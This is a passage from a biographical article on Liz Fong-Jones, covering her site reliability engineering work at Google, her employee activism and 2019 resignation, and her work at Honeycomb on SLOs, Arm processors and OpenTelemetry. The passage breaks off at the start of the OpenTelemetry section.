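# The career of Liz Fong-Jones: from Google site reliability engineer to Honeycomb field CTO and technical fellow

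## Site reliability engineering at Google, 2008 to 2018

Liz Fong-Jones is a site reliability engineer, an engineer who keeps large software services running. She worked at Google from January 2008 to early 2019. In February 2019 she joined Honeycomb, which sells tools for finding out what running software is doing. She started there as a developer advocate (an engineer who publicly teaches a company's technology and reports users' needs back to it). She was its field CTO, a senior technical adviser to customers, from October 2022 to December 2025, and has been a technical fellow since January 2026. The Honeycomb dates come from her website, lizthegrey.

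Fong-Jones began working in operations before she had a degree. According to The Org's career profile, *Liz Fong-Jones*, she was technical operations manager at the game studio Three Rings Design from March 2005 to January 2008, working on the online game Puzzle Pirates. She was also studying at Caltech at the time. She received her computer science degree from MIT in 2014, six years into her time at Google. In O11ycast's *Customer Reliability Engineering with Google’s Liz Fong-Jones*, an October 2018 interview, she complained that companies trying to copy Google look for a veteran administrator who can also code and has a degree from a top-ten school. Such people are very rare, and she thought the companies would do much better to train the staff they can get.

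### What a site reliability engineer does

Software companies traditionally had one group to write programs and another to run them. *Introducing Google Customer Reliability Engineering (CRE)* (Rensin, 2016) describes the two as warring kingdoms. Developers wanted to release features as fast as possible. Operators, whose pagers went off at 3am, preferred to release nothing, since new bugs come from new code.

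Google began practicing site reliability engineering (SRE) in the early 2000s. Ben Treynor Sloss, a Google vice-president of engineering, coined the term, which refers to both the practice and the job. *How SRE Relates to DevOps*, a 2018 Google book chapter that Fong-Jones co-wrote, gives SRE's basic tenet as the idea that running systems well is a software problem. For example, an engineer who has to restart the same program by hand every week should automate the restart or, better, find out why the program stops.

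Google uses the word "toil" for manual, repetitive operational work that a machine could do, such as the weekly restart. SREs at Google may spend at most 50% of their time on it. The co-authors prefer that people see this limit as a guarantee rather than a cap, because it reserves the other half of the week for engineering work that lasts. A team that automates everything it can is left with only the chores it can't automate, and these gradually take up its time unless it takes on more services or moves to something else.

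Product teams at Google own their services by default, and most services never get a site reliability engineering (SRE) team. When a service does get one, the two teams share ownership and use the same tools. When something breaks, they write a blameless postmortem, a review that looks for the missing safeguard without assigning blame, because engineers who expect punishment have a motive to hide what happened, and then nobody learns what to fix.

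### Error budgets

Almost no service should aim for perfect reliability. In a 2018 talk by Fong-Jones's team, transcribed in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, her colleague Kristina Bennett explained that each step towards 100% costs exponentially more and benefits users less and less. The team therefore sets a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how well a service must work for its users over a set period.

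In the Google Cloud Platform Podcast's *SRE vs Devops with Liz Fong-Jones and Seth Vargo*, from May 2018, Fong-Jones built the idea up from a single measurement. Take the time Google's home page needs to load, and ask whether 95% of loads finish within 150 milliseconds. At any moment the answer is yes or no. An SLO then fixes how often it has to be yes, say 99.99% of the time. (A service level agreement is something else, a promise to a customer with a penalty attached, such as money back.)

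The error budget is one minus the SLO, the amount of failure that the target permits. If the SLO is 99.9% over 30 days, the budget is 0.1% of 43,200 minutes, or 43.2 minutes of total outage. Counted in requests, a service that receives 10 million in that period may fail 10,000 of them. The two measures can differ because an outage in the middle of the night uses as many minutes as an equally long one at noon but causes far fewer failed requests.

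Most faults are partial, so engineers also watch how fast a service uses up its error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives figures for the same 99.9% target. A service that steadily fails 0.1% of requests uses up its budget in a month. If it fails 1% of requests, the budget lasts three days, and in a complete outage it lasts 43 minutes. The scheme works badly for services with little traffic. At ten requests an hour, the target allows seven failures a month, and a single failure uses up 13.9% of the budget.

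Google's own writers differ on how severe the response should be when a team has used up its error budget. Rensin says the developers must put all their engineering time into fixing the problem and making the system more stable. In a blog post, Fong-Jones's team (Google Cloud, 2018) calls a freeze on new features the standard response but also a drastic last resort, and suggests first trying an agreed shift of working time from features to reliability. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, adds that halting change is undesirable and that the policy is not a punishment for missing the target.

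Seth Vargo, a Google developer advocate who appeared on the podcast episode with Fong-Jones, asked her why a team in a hurry would comply with an error budget. She said that SREs first argue and escalate. If the developers still insist on taking wild risks, Google can pull its SREs off the project and leave the developers to run it themselves, because other projects are waiting for SRE support. She conceded that this needs an executive willing to back it. Without one, she expected the SREs to get tired of being woken up and leave.

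### From engineer to manager, 2008 to 2017

According to The Org, Fong-Jones's first post at Google was as a site reliability engineer, from January 2008 to May 2011, when she provided on-call support for internal applications and worked on some technical projects. She was then a senior site reliability engineer until May 2015. She worked on eight teams in her ten-odd years at the company, according to DevOpsDays' speaker page *Liz Fong-Jones*.

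There is little public record of Fong-Jones's work in those early years. Her biographies repeatedly mention Google Flights but don't describe what she did there. Her work on the Cloud Load Balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over many machines, is slightly better documented. Her website lists it alongside the Google Front End, a giant relay for requests to google.com, which she has described working on. Google's load balancers are built from layers of these front ends, so the two entries may well refer to closely related work.

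From June 2015 to June 2017, Fong-Jones was a manager of site reliability engineers at Google, where she and John Tobin ran the team for Bigtable, the company's large-scale storage system. *Interrupt Reduction Projects* (Beyer, Tobin and Fong-Jones, 2016) is an unusually frank account of how that team had been wasting its time.

The problem was tickets, which are requests that need an answer within days and take minutes or hours to resolve. Many Google teams had at first assigned them to everyone in turn, so nobody could concentrate. Teams usually responded by giving all tickets to the secondary on-call engineer at each of their two sites, with a vague instruction to fix recurring causes in any spare time. But when tickets took, for example, 1.2 people's time, splitting them between two people on two continents left neither with enough uninterrupted time to fix those causes. The split also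 tempted each site to leave unpleasant tickets for the other.

The Bigtable team assigned one person to work only on tickets and kept another free of tickets to spend the week on a small project that would prevent them, chosen from a list of about ten. The sites swapped roles each quarter. One person could handle all the tickets most of the time, which the three authors take as proof that some people had not been concentrating on them before.

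Their first project was a web form. In mid-2015 customers were opening more than 30 tickets a week, up from more than 20 a year earlier, and many needed only a link to the right document. The form asked customers a series of questions, then either sent them to the documentation or an automated tool, or collected the details an engineer would need. The team had discussed the form for two years and built it in about two weeks. New tickets then fell to just over 15 a week.

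That is a good result, but it comes from one team's before-and-after count with no comparison group, and the new rota began at about the same time as the form. Beyer and colleagues admit that tickets nobody files are hard to measure. They also noticed that the remaining tickets were harder, because customers who got better service began asking for help with complicated problems.

### Customer Reliability Engineering and the July 2018 outage

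In July 2017 Fong-Jones gave up managing and became a staff site reliability engineer in Customer Reliability Engineering, a group Google had announced in October 2016. Rensin argued for the group by pointing out that the reliability of a customer's application is the reliability of the underlying cloud multiplied by that of the customer's own design, code and operations. If Google's cloud is 99.99% reliable and the customer's code is 99% reliable, users get about 98.99%, and they would hardly notice further improvement on Google's side.

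So Google offered to work on the customer's side. Its engineers would inspect an important application's code, design and operating procedures, then tell the customer what gaps they found and what error budget the system could support. Customers who passed the review received shared monitoring, and their alerts also paged Google's engineers. Google charged no money for this, but customers had to do a great deal of work. Google would stop sharing on-call duty with any customer who stopped fixing bugs or attending postmortems, and Rensin expected the overwhelming majority of customers to decline the offer.

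Many of Fong-Jones's clients were big banks, some of which had run their systems the same way for up to twenty years. She told O11ycast that she advised them to take the techniques they needed from Google and leave the rest. She also gave a private introduction to SRE to dozens of current and prospective customers, according to *Older Talks*, a list on her website.

She still carried a pager, as one of 30 or 40 volunteers who coordinated the response when a failure was too broad for any single team. Her first incident in that role was on 17 July 2018, when Google's cloud load balancers returned errors for between 33% and 87% of requests over 32 minutes, as Google Cloud (2018) reported the next day. For a customer with the 99.9% target worked out above, the outage would have used roughly a quarter to two thirds of the month's error budget.

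Fong-Jones describes the outage in *When Fixing an Outage Means Staying Out of the Way* (2026), an episode of Virtual Domain-Driven Design's podcast. While the people on the emergency call were still looking for the cause, an engineer whom nobody had thought to page called in to say that their own change was probably at fault and that they had already begun to undo it. The change was part of a safety measure meant to expose a new version to a tiny fraction of traffic, but every front end had to receive information about the test machine, and that information caused the front ends to crash.

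Fong-Jones tells this story to show the value of blamelessness, since an engineer afraid of losing their job might have kept quiet. Google's report is a safer source for the scale of the failure, because she was recalling it nearly eight years later. She remembered almost every Google Cloud service being down, but Google listed several kinds of traffic that did not pass through these load balancers and kept working. The phone call appears only in her account.

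A few weeks later, in August 2018, she became a staff developer advocate, her last post at Google. By then she was also a prominent advocate among the company's employees.

### SRE and DevOps

Most people outside Google who cared about these problems in 2018 called their approach DevOps, a broad set of practices and culture meant to end the separation between those who write software and those who run it. Vargo dates the movement's official start to around 2009. Fong-Jones and Vargo addressed whether SRE was a rival to DevOps in the podcast and a series of YouTube videos. Fong-Jones answered at more length in the chapter she wrote with Niall Richard Murphy, Betsy Beyer and others for *The Site Reliability Workbook*.

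The slogan of Google's chapter, "class SRE implements interface DevOps", is a programmer's joke. In several programming languages, an interface lists what a piece of code must be able to do, and a class that implements the interface supplies the instructions for doing it. On this view, DevOps is the list and SRE supplies the instructions. A company following DevOps should measure things, for example, and SRE specifies that it should measure whether users are getting what they came for, set an SLO, and change its plans when the budget runs out. Vargo gave the example that DevOps treats accidents as normal but doesn't require a postmortem, while SRE makes the postmortem a fixed part of the job.

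The co-authors find that DevOps and SRE have a lot in common. Both favour small, frequent changes over big, rare ones, depend on measurement and good tools, and need developers and operators to work together. Their motives differ somewhat, and Fong-Jones gave the clearest example on the podcast when she talked about automatic testing and release. DevOps people favour it on principle, while SREs arrive at it by working out what threatens their SLO, because manual releases go wrong more often and use up both the error budget and the hours set aside for toil.

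The differences lie mostly in scope. DevOps addresses the whole organisation and has little to offer on how to run a particular service day to day. SRE is strong on running services, but the co-authors admit it has relatively little to contribute on breaking down barriers between departments. This weakens the slogan, because ending that separation is the first item on the DevOps list, and a class that skips an item does not fully implement its interface. The body of the chapter claims only that SRE implements some of the DevOps philosophy.

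Fong-Jones and her co-authors acknowledge that several of Google's practices depend on its size. A company of 20 people with one product cannot sensibly enforce an error budget by threatening to withdraw operational support from that product. Google's SREs also had a single shared codebase and excellent in-house tools, and the co-authors call it naive to suppose that these had nothing to do with the SREs' success. The co-authors' comparison of SRE with DevOps rests on experience, mostly Google's, and includes no figures. A smaller firm could still use the practices that don't need a large staff, such as SLOs and blameless reviews.

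### Debugging without more dashboards

Engineers can use an SLO to detect that users are unhappy, but not to find out why. Fong-Jones addressed that problem in a talk on 29 March 2018 with Adam Mckaig, an SRE on Google's internal monitoring system. *Resolving Outages Faster with Better Debugging Strategies* (Fong-Jones and Mckaig, 2018) starts from the complaint that engineers spend a lot of time building dashboards but still cannot work out what is wrong when the pager goes off.

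Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself, such as metrics, logs and traces. A dashboard shows charts of that data chosen in advance, so it works well for faults that somebody foresaw. Modern services often consist of dozens or hundreds of small programs that call one another, and their faults tend to involve combinations of conditions, such as a particular program, data centre and software version. With 100 programs, 20 data centres and five software versions, there are 10,000 combinations even before separating customers, too many to chart in advance or look through in an emergency.

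Fong-Jones and Mckaig recommended ad hoc queries and traces instead of more charts. An ad hoc query is a question the engineer makes up on the spot. A trace records one request's path through the programs that handle it and the time each step took.

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop misses its SLO because 2% of purchases take more than three seconds. The average looks normal, so the engineer plots all the response times as a heat map, which shows how many requests fall into each band of speed, and finds a small separate cluster of slow ones. Grouping these by data centre shows no pattern, but grouping them by software version shows that nearly all went through the newest release. The engineer then opens the trace of one slow purchase and sees that payment took 40 milliseconds, the stock check 30, and an address lookup 2.8 seconds. The trace of a fast purchase has no such delay.

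The engineer now has a theory that the new release broke the address lookup, and can test it with one more query to see whether the other slow purchases also wait there. If they do, the engineer goes back to the old release and watches the cluster disappear. Otherwise, the engineer rules out that theory and keeps searching.

A query across thousands of requests can link a slowdown to a release without showing what in the release is slow. A trace shows the mechanism, but a single trace may be a fluke, so each is weak without the other. In *Debugging Microservices*, a QCon New York interview about a later presentation of the talk, Fong-Jones described the aim as seeing the forest and the trees at once.

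The interviewer objected that most companies do not have Google's infrastructure. The speakers had used Dapper, Google's internal tracing tool, for their examples. Mckaig said this was deliberate, so that nobody would mistake the talk for a sales pitch. Fong-Jones replied that usable tools already existed outside Google and that people only had to put them together in the right way. She thought many engineers saw no value in tracing because it had been unwieldy, and she expected that to change soon.

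She later described the subject of the talk as observability, or how well engineers can work out what is happening inside a system from its telemetry. In The Prodcast's *Creating Systems that are Safe with Liz Fong-Jones*, an interview from her years as field CTO, she called observability a spectrum, with basic monitoring near the low end. She also recalled seeing many people adopt SLOs and then get stuck when a dashboard turned red and they had no way to find out why. That was one of her reasons for joining Honeycomb, which had tools for investigating such problems but no SLO product when she arrived.

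## Employee advocacy at Google and the resignation of 2019

For about nine years, alongside her engineering jobs at Google, Fong-Jones informally collected colleagues' concerns, raised them with executives and reported back. The company seems to have welcomed this work for most of that time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019), executives at times invited her and a select few others to speak for employees. In 2013 and 2016, she won companywide citizenship awards that came with extra stock for this work.

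Fong-Jones began her advocacy at Google in 2010 with efforts to improve its products. Fast Company called this early work "equity engineering" in a 2018 profile, which she excerpts on her website. The work involved finding products that failed people in marginalised groups and getting them fixed, for example by making sure people with impaired sight or hearing could use them. Such faults are usually oversights, and an engineer can often get one fixed by pointing it out. Her first big dispute was harder to resolve because executives had chosen the policy she objected to.

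### The Google+ names dispute

Google launched the social network Google+ in mid-2011 and required people to use their real names. Fong-Jones and other employee representatives had drafted a petition against the rule, in 2010 according to the Los Angeles Times. She later argued in an essay, quoted at length in Packt Hub's *I can no longer bail out a raft with a teaspoon*, that the rule would shut out some teachers, therapists, LGBT+ people and others who need a separate identity for privacy or safety. A therapist, for instance, may not want patients to find her family photographs.

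Google publicly defended itself by arguing that different products call for different rules. Bradley Horowitz, a Google vice-president, said that people could use Gmail under a pseudonym but that Google+ belonged "for now" with Google Checkout, a payment service (Fortune, 2011). The comparison was weak because a payment service has to know who is paying, whereas friends can talk under nicknames.

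The executives launched with the rule anyway, and a public outcry followed. After a long series of conversations with Fong-Jones and her colleagues, Google dropped the requirement. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Our History* describes three years of growing pressure before the policy was completely gone, which puts the end in 2014. (Business Insider India's *A prominent former Googler says she has 'grave concerns'* (2019) has the launch in 2010 and a public apology two years later, but the launch date is wrong.)

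It is hard to say how much of this was her doing. In *Inside Google's Civil War*, Kowitt (2019) credits her with leading the effort, while the union credits internal and external campaigns together. She and the campaigns probably needed each other, since the outcry gave executives a reason to change the rule and she gave them someone to negotiate with.

Google had no union then, and colleagues came to treat Fong-Jones as an unofficial union representative after she took up a grievance, negotiated over it and explained the new policy to the employees who had complained. She told the Los Angeles Times that this worked because managers trusted employees to keep negotiations and disputes inside the company. However, keeping disputes internal left her little recourse if executives refused employees' requests.

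### From persuasion to organising

In 2017, during an argument over Google's diversity programmes, some employees leaked colleagues' internal comments to outside websites. Fong-Jones and others asked management to stop the leaks and concluded that it wouldn't. In October they met with Coworker.org, a nonprofit that usually helps low-wage workers, for training on their legal rights and advice on strategy.

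The training corrected a common belief at Google that the company could forbid employees to speak to the press without approval. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that anyone who did so had once become a pariah. But US labour law protects employees who discuss their working conditions, including with reporters, though it doesn't protect those who reveal confidential product plans. Fong-Jones observed this distinction strictly for the next year, partly because she thought product leaks gave management a good excuse to tell employees less.

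In January 2018, Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former employees described their working conditions to Wired. Members of the group then explained why in an internal post, but some colleagues still objected that the group had made the company's internal problems public.

In February, Fong-Jones and others organised a petition for a safer workplace, with better moderation of internal mailing lists and more openness about how human resources conducts investigations. By late June, more than 2,600 employees had signed, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fong-Jones excerpts. Google issued new rules for internal discussion that month. The organisers said the rules did too little for employees who speak up about racism and sexism.

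Employee advocacy was safer for software engineers than for most workers. Fong-Jones told Fast Company in 2018 that companies regard engineering as a source of profit and find engineers expensive to replace, "and that's where a lot of our power comes from". The temporary and contract workers who made up more than half of Google's workforce had much less power.

Kowitt found that site reliability engineers led much of the organising. Their job is to look for weaknesses and challenge risky plans, and they were used to raising faults in blameless postmortems. Fong-Jones described ethical problems in the same terms, treating a scandal in the press like an outage that an earlier warning should have prevented. "Ethics crises are a process failure," she told an audience of software developers in 2018, and she called news coverage of employee protests a "failure mode" caused by stubborn management.

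### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used artificial intelligence to analyse drone footage. Google became a subcontractor in 2017, but most of its employees learned of this only in February 2018, from a post on the company's internal social network. Kowitt attributes the post to "an employee", but Wired's August 2019 history of the period identifies her as Fong-Jones, who wrote that she had "grave concerns" that Google might be helping the US military carry out drone strikes.

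Fong-Jones was still trying to settle the matter inside the company. When the internal discussion leaked to The Intercept, a news site, and a reporter asked her for comment, she feared that managers would feel cornered and stop listening. Wired reports that she offered to help them catch the leaker. The offer was odd for a labour organiser, but it fits her distinction between working conditions and product plans and shows how much she still relied on executives' trust.

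Others carried the campaign further. Several senior engineers had objected to Maven before most of the company knew about it. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract, and nearly 5,000 eventually signed the letter. Organisers had someone ask about Maven at every weekly all-staff meeting and counted the people who resigned over it. Management held three town halls to defend the project. In April the letter reached the New York Times.

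In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that pledge.

Most of the activists counted June 2018 as a win, though Google kept working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity. Pichai played down their influence, saying "We don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who build AI. Both accounts could be true, since some of the objectors were senior engineers. Fong-Jones's contribution is clearer at the start of the campaign than at the end, because she told the company about the contract in a post, while thousands of others put pressure on Google.

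### The walkout and the strike fund

On 1 November 2018, about 20,000 Google employees in 50 cities stopped work. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google paid a departing executive $90 million despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company found credible. Claire Stapleton, who worked at YouTube, proposed the protest and planned it with colleagues in a few days. Fong-Jones was a prominent supporter, but the Los Angeles Times' account of the planning doesn't name her among those who started it.

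The walkout was far larger than the petition or the Maven letter, in a workforce of around 100,000 across Google and its parent company. It also sounded more like a labour dispute. Logic, a technology magazine, noted that many people carried signs equating women's rights with workers' rights. Some organisers had previously avoided such language for fear of putting off well-paid colleagues.

The demands included an end to forced arbitration (a rule that keeps employees' disputes with the company out of court), equal treatment for contract workers and an employee representative on the board. Within about a week, Google made arbitration optional for sexual misconduct cases and promised better training and reporting. Truthout noted that Google's reply did not address contract workers or the board seat.

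The board seat mattered most to Fong-Jones. She pledged to resign, giving up about half a million dollars in stock, if Google had not put an employee on its board by 1 February 2019. She told Kowitt that employees are well placed to understand the issues. A seat would also have replaced her informal role with a formal one, so that employees' access to executives no longer depended on goodwill. Google maintained that the activists were a small, vocal group who didn't represent employees at large, a claim that electing a representative could have tested.

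Fong-Jones had declined to discuss Maven with Fast Company because talking about product decisions could get her fired. But on 27 November 2018 she signed a public letter against Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google had been developing in secret until The Intercept revealed it that August.

Two days later The Intercept reported that Google had sidelined its own security and privacy staff in the rush to build the search engine. Fong-Jones called for a walkout if Google launched it without their approval, as Boing Boing (2018) reported the same day. She offered to match the first $100,000 that colleagues pledged to a strike fund for people who stopped work or resigned. She worried most about those on H-1B visas, who need an employer to stay in the United States.

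Colleagues pledged the $100,000 in about three hours. An early count showed $115,000 from 19 current and two former employees, an average of nearly $5,500 each. By 3 December the total, including Fong-Jones's share, was about $250,000. The pledges were non-binding and came from a couple of dozen well-paid people, so they are weak evidence that thousands would have gone on strike.

The threatened strike did not happen. By the end of the year Google had told everyone on Dragonfly, its search project for China, that it was reassigning them, and it later said it had no plans to launch search there. The union attributes this outcome to criticism from workers and human rights organisations. Google had always described the project as exploratory, so the strike threat may have made little difference.

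### The resignation

On 20 December 2018, Fong-Jones wrote on Twitter that she had found her next job, "barring Google suddenly becoming cooperative" with the walkout demands. She submitted her resignation on 3 January 2019 and gave 25 February as her last day.

Her posts that day, collected by Packt Hub (2019), give two reasons for leaving. One was what Google had become over her 11 years there, particularly a lack of accountability that she thought led to poor working conditions for minorities, though she added that the decision "isn't a reflection on my team". The other was burnout from doing necessary work "as second shift work", on top of her engineering job. In Axios' *Scoop*, published the next day, she said she would have quit quietly long before if she hadn't cared about the company, and that she could see no way to stay without burning out.

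She made the full case in an essay on 13 February, describing a pattern in which employees warn managers about a decision, managers ignore them, and a public backlash then forces managers to back down and ask the same employees for help. Her main example was Google+. She wrote that relations had worsened over the previous two years, and that the $90 million payment had "utterly shattered employees' trust and goodwill in management". Google had also asked the US labour board to overturn a ruling that let employees organise over company email. The company's response to the walkout finally convinced her to leave. She compared her position to bailing out a raft with a teaspoon while the people steering punched holes in it, and said she was putting her health first by moving to a fairer workplace.

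Fong-Jones gives only her side of the argument in the essay. She objected that Google had ended forced arbitration only for sexual misconduct, but later that month Google ended it for all disputes with its employees. Google never met the demand for a board seat. Fong-Jones told the Washington Post on 20 February that the company's response to that demand had been "completely inadequate", and she backed an investor's proposal to create the seat.

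She also told Cheddar, a news site, that the most painful thing was that the person who exposed Dragonfly had gone to the press first because they didn't feel safe raising it internally. She blamed the company for the leak, though a year earlier she had offered to help catch a leaker.

By then she had already left. The Los Angeles Times reported that after she gave notice, Google pressed her to leave a month earlier and agreed to accelerate $90,000 of stock grants as severance. Recode still called her a Google employee on 18 January, while Business Insider India and Weston, who interviewed her for Cheddar, both said in mid-February that she had left in January. Her last day therefore fell in the second half of January, probably around the 25th, a few days before her own deadline for the board seat. The Los Angeles Times article gives both January and February as her departure date, but February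 is probably the date she had announced.

Fong-Jones filed a complaint that Google's human resources department had retaliated against her by trying to push her out before her notice ended. Google investigated and found the complaint unfounded, according to Wired. That finding is weak evidence because Google was judging its own conduct, but her evidence is not strong either. She told the Los Angeles Times that the hurry showed the company was afraid of her organising. That may be true, but employers often prefer a departing employee to leave early, and she accepted the terms. Google told the newspaper that it doesn't comment on individual cases and broadly denied retaliating against activists.

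### What became of the strike fund

In the February essay, Fong-Jones promised her payout, which she put at $100,000, to Google workers who might face retaliation for organising, especially contractors and people on H-1B visas. Other workers had pledged a further $150,000. The two sums add up to the $250,000 reported in December, so she probably used the payout to keep her promise to match.

She did not want to manage a large pool of money alone, so she worked with Coworker.org to set up the Solidarity Fund, which Vanian (2022) describes in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal*. The fund first supported only Google employees, then opened to workers at other technology companies. Applicants had to show that they were helping colleagues organise or campaigning for workers' rights in the industry. The application process, including interviews, usually took four to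 six weeks. The fund could also pay some legal fees.

By January 2022 the fund had raised about $550,000 and given $2,500 each to 56 people, $140,000 in all. Many donations came from technology workers and ranged from $2 to $10,000. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic fund set up by eBay's founder, gave $350,000 towards the start-up costs.

Fong-Jones had raised the first pledges to support a mass strike by engineers, but the fund ended up paying small stipends to individual organisers, some in much lower-paid jobs. A grant of $2,500 was less than a week's pay at Google, where median pay was almost $200,000 a year. It meant far more to Jordan Flowers, an Amazon warehouse worker on disability leave, who told Vanian that the money let him travel to more rallies.

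The Coworker Solidarity Fund, as it is now known, reports that it has paid more than $900,000 to over 300 workers. It also set up the *Googlers Emergency Fund*, which offers up to $3,000 and gives priority to people affected by Google's firings after protests over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government and military. The emergency fund has closed to applications until more donations arrive. The organisation's staff page lists Fong-Jones as president of the board, with the job title she held at Honeycomb until December 2025.

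## Developer advocate and field CTO at Honeycomb, 2019 to 2025

Honeycomb collects telemetry from its customers' software and lets their engineers search it. Charity Majors and Christine Yen, who had both worked at the Facebook subsidiary Parse, founded the company and put its debugging tool on general sale in April 2017, as Fortune (2017) reported. In *Creating a Buzz Around B2B Software*, a talk given weeks after Fong-Jones arrived, Yen (2019) described the product as a tool for understanding complex software systems.

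A program that uses Honeycomb sends it an event for each piece of work, such as one web request. Engineers can add as many fields to the event as they want, including the customer, the data centre, the software version and the time taken. Honeycomb indexes every field, so engineers can group or filter by any of them almost as soon as the event arrives. Fong-Jones had recommended this kind of ad hoc query in her 2018 debugging talk.

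In a February 2019 essay, Fong-Jones wrote that she made the move partly because she hoped for a fairer workplace. She also wanted to help teams that had adopted SLOs but couldn't investigate when they missed one. In *Honeycomb Welcomes New Field CTO*, Majors described the decision as risky because Honeycomb was a start-up with uncertain finances. Fong-Jones became its first developer advocate and a principal engineer, so she worked on the product and taught people to use it. For example, Honeycomb credits her with guiding the site reliability team at Clover Health, a US health insurer, when it started using SLOs.

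### The SLO product

Danyel Fisher, a design researcher at Honeycomb, writes in *Challenges with Implementing SLOs* (March 2020) that Fong-Jones arrived "carrying the banner of SLOs" (service level objectives). Fisher helped build Honeycomb's SLO product, which the company had released a few months before the post.

To set an SLO, the customer first writes a test that marks each event as good, bad or not applicable. Events marked not applicable, such as the company's own test traffic, don't count. Honeycomb calculates the SLO from the same events that engineers use for debugging, so it still has the full record of every failure it counts.

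An engineer who gets an alert sees the failed events marked on a heat map. A feature called BubbleUp then compares failed events with successful ones across every field and shows which fields differ. The engineer doesn't have to guess which fields to group by, and can then open the trace of a failed request. In one case Fisher describes, the email field showed that a single user had caused all the lost error budget, so the company could contact that person. Fong-Jones told The Prodcast that BubbleUp finds correlations but can't determine which are causes, so engineers still have to test their theories.

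Fisher and Fong-Jones acknowledged that they had put off building alerts, and that users' early enthusiasm faded because nothing prompted them to look at their SLOs. So Honeycomb built alerts that predict when the budget will run out, using the last hour to project the next four. In *Cultivating Production Excellence*, Fong-Jones explains that if the budget will be gone in ten hours, somebody should get out of bed, while a slow loss can wait for a working day.

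The first version of the alerts searched weeks of data every minute and cost Honeycomb $10,000 in cloud charges in one day. Honeycomb's most expensive query until then had cost about 25 cents. The engineers began storing results for reuse, but some were approximations, and a wrong one then stayed in use for a long time. One customer's estimate hovered around the four-hour threshold, so the alert kept switching on and off until Honeycomb added a buffer of about 10%.

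Fisher, in *Pitfalls in Measuring SLOs*, describes a harder problem, which he calls bankruptcy. One failure pushed an error budget to -169% and still counted against it a month later, so the team received no further alerts. Customers got round this by deleting the SLO and recreating it. This is partly a weakness of error budgets themselves, since a budget that has already run out can't trigger an alert about the next failure.

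Low traffic also causes problems for SLOs, as Google had found. Fisher recommends tens of thousands of events a day for a 99.9% target, and advises against a separate SLO for each customer because few customers generate that many. The drawback is that a combined SLO may not show when every request from a small customer fails.

Honeycomb's own engineers were slow to trust the product. One night an SLO alert went off at 1:29 am, when about 1.5% of requests were failing, and someone wondered whether it was a blip. The alert went off again at 6:25. The team didn't discover until 9:55, when the service was heading for a complete outage, that its servers were running out of memory and crashing. It had no conventional alert for such crashes. The team fixed the fault at 10:32, nine hours after the first alert, and gave SLO alerts more prominence afterward.

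Fisher and Fong-Jones (2020) presented these lessons at an online conference in *Pitfalls in Measuring SLOs*. Most of the evidence comes from Honeycomb, which sells the product, including Fong-Jones's remark that SLOs became one of its top-selling features. It is still better evidence than most vendors offer, because so much of it concerns Honeycomb's own mistakes.

### The move to Arm processors

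Infrastructure was Honeycomb's largest expense after staff, and it grew with traffic. In December 2019 Amazon announced Graviton2, a server processor that uses the Arm design found in most phones instead of the x86 design found in most servers. Amazon promised lower costs and better performance, but programs compiled for x86 have to be recompiled to run on Arm.

Fong-Jones tried the new processor over a few spare afternoons, starting with the ingest service, which checks incoming telemetry and passes it on. *Optimizing cost and performance with arm64* (Fong-Jones, 2021) explains that this was Honeycomb's busiest service and the easiest to move. It stores no data, so engineers can add or remove machines freely, and the number it needs depends only on processor use. Honeycomb had also written it in Go, whose compiler can produce Arm programs on an x86 machine.

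Honeycomb runs three copies of its system. Production handles customers' telemetry, "dogfood" analyses the telemetry that production emits, and "kibble" monitors dogfood. Fong-Jones ran her test in dogfood, where a fault couldn't lose customers' data and kibble could record the results. She started with a single Arm machine, then raised Arm's share to 20% and compared the Arm machines with x86 machines running the same version of the code. Honeycomb's own code needed no changes. Most of the work, about 15 hours over two weeks, went into the configuration and security tools around it, several of which had no Arm version.

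In March 2020, Fong-Jones reported in Honeycomb's *Observations on ARM64 & AWS’s Amazon EC2 M6g Instances* that the service needed 30% fewer machines and that each cost 10% less. Together these cut the bill by 37% (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63), which she rounded to 40%. A year later she said the same test had needed only 20% fewer machines, which would make the saving 28%.

The results in production were better. Honeycomb began moving its ingest service to Arm processors in May 2020, and Fong-Jones wrote in an April 2021 retrospective for the company that the saving on ingestion had risen to over 40% once newer machine types became available. By then, 92% of the company's processors were Arm.

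For the query engine, which also does the indexing, Fong-Jones chose speed over savings and reported three times the performance for 10% more money. She says in the abstract of her October 2021 talk that the total cost of compute fell by 40%, but it could hardly have fallen that far if the query engine cost more, unless she was allowing for growth in traffic. It is safest to read the 40% as a saving on ingestion. Arm, whose designs the processors use, puts the saving at 50% in a case study, but her figures don't support that.

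Response times improved less than costs did. In the ingest test, typical responses were somewhat faster and there were far fewer very slow ones, but the delay for users only "improved modestly", according to the abstract. During the migration, Amazon at one point ran out of the discounted spare machines that the query engine used. When Honeycomb moved Kafka, the software that queues events between ingestion and indexing, it changed the storage arrangement and the machine type at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the processor contributed.

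Cheaper processors did not solve the problem of sudden, very large queries. Most queries are small, but an engineer in the middle of an outage sometimes needs to search terabytes at once, and a cluster big enough to do that quickly would sit idle for most of the day. Honeycomb sends these large queries to Amazon's Lambda, a "serverless" product that runs small pieces of code on demand. *Using Serverless Functions for Real-time Observability* (Fong-Jones and Kerr, 2022) discusses renting 20,000 parallel workers on Lambda. Jessica Kerr, another Honeycomb developer advocate, said the approach made responses about ten times faster but warned of many difficulties, often unexpected ones.

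### OpenTelemetry

Before a company can analyse telemetry, its engineers have to add code to their programs to produce it. If that code works with only one vendor's product, changing vendors means redoing the work, perhaps in hundreds of programs. OpenTelemetry, an open standard and set of tools for producing and collecting telemetry, avoids much of that rework. In a post that OpsMatters republished, Honeycomb promoted it as a way to escape vendor lock-in, since customers can add the code once and send the data anywhere.

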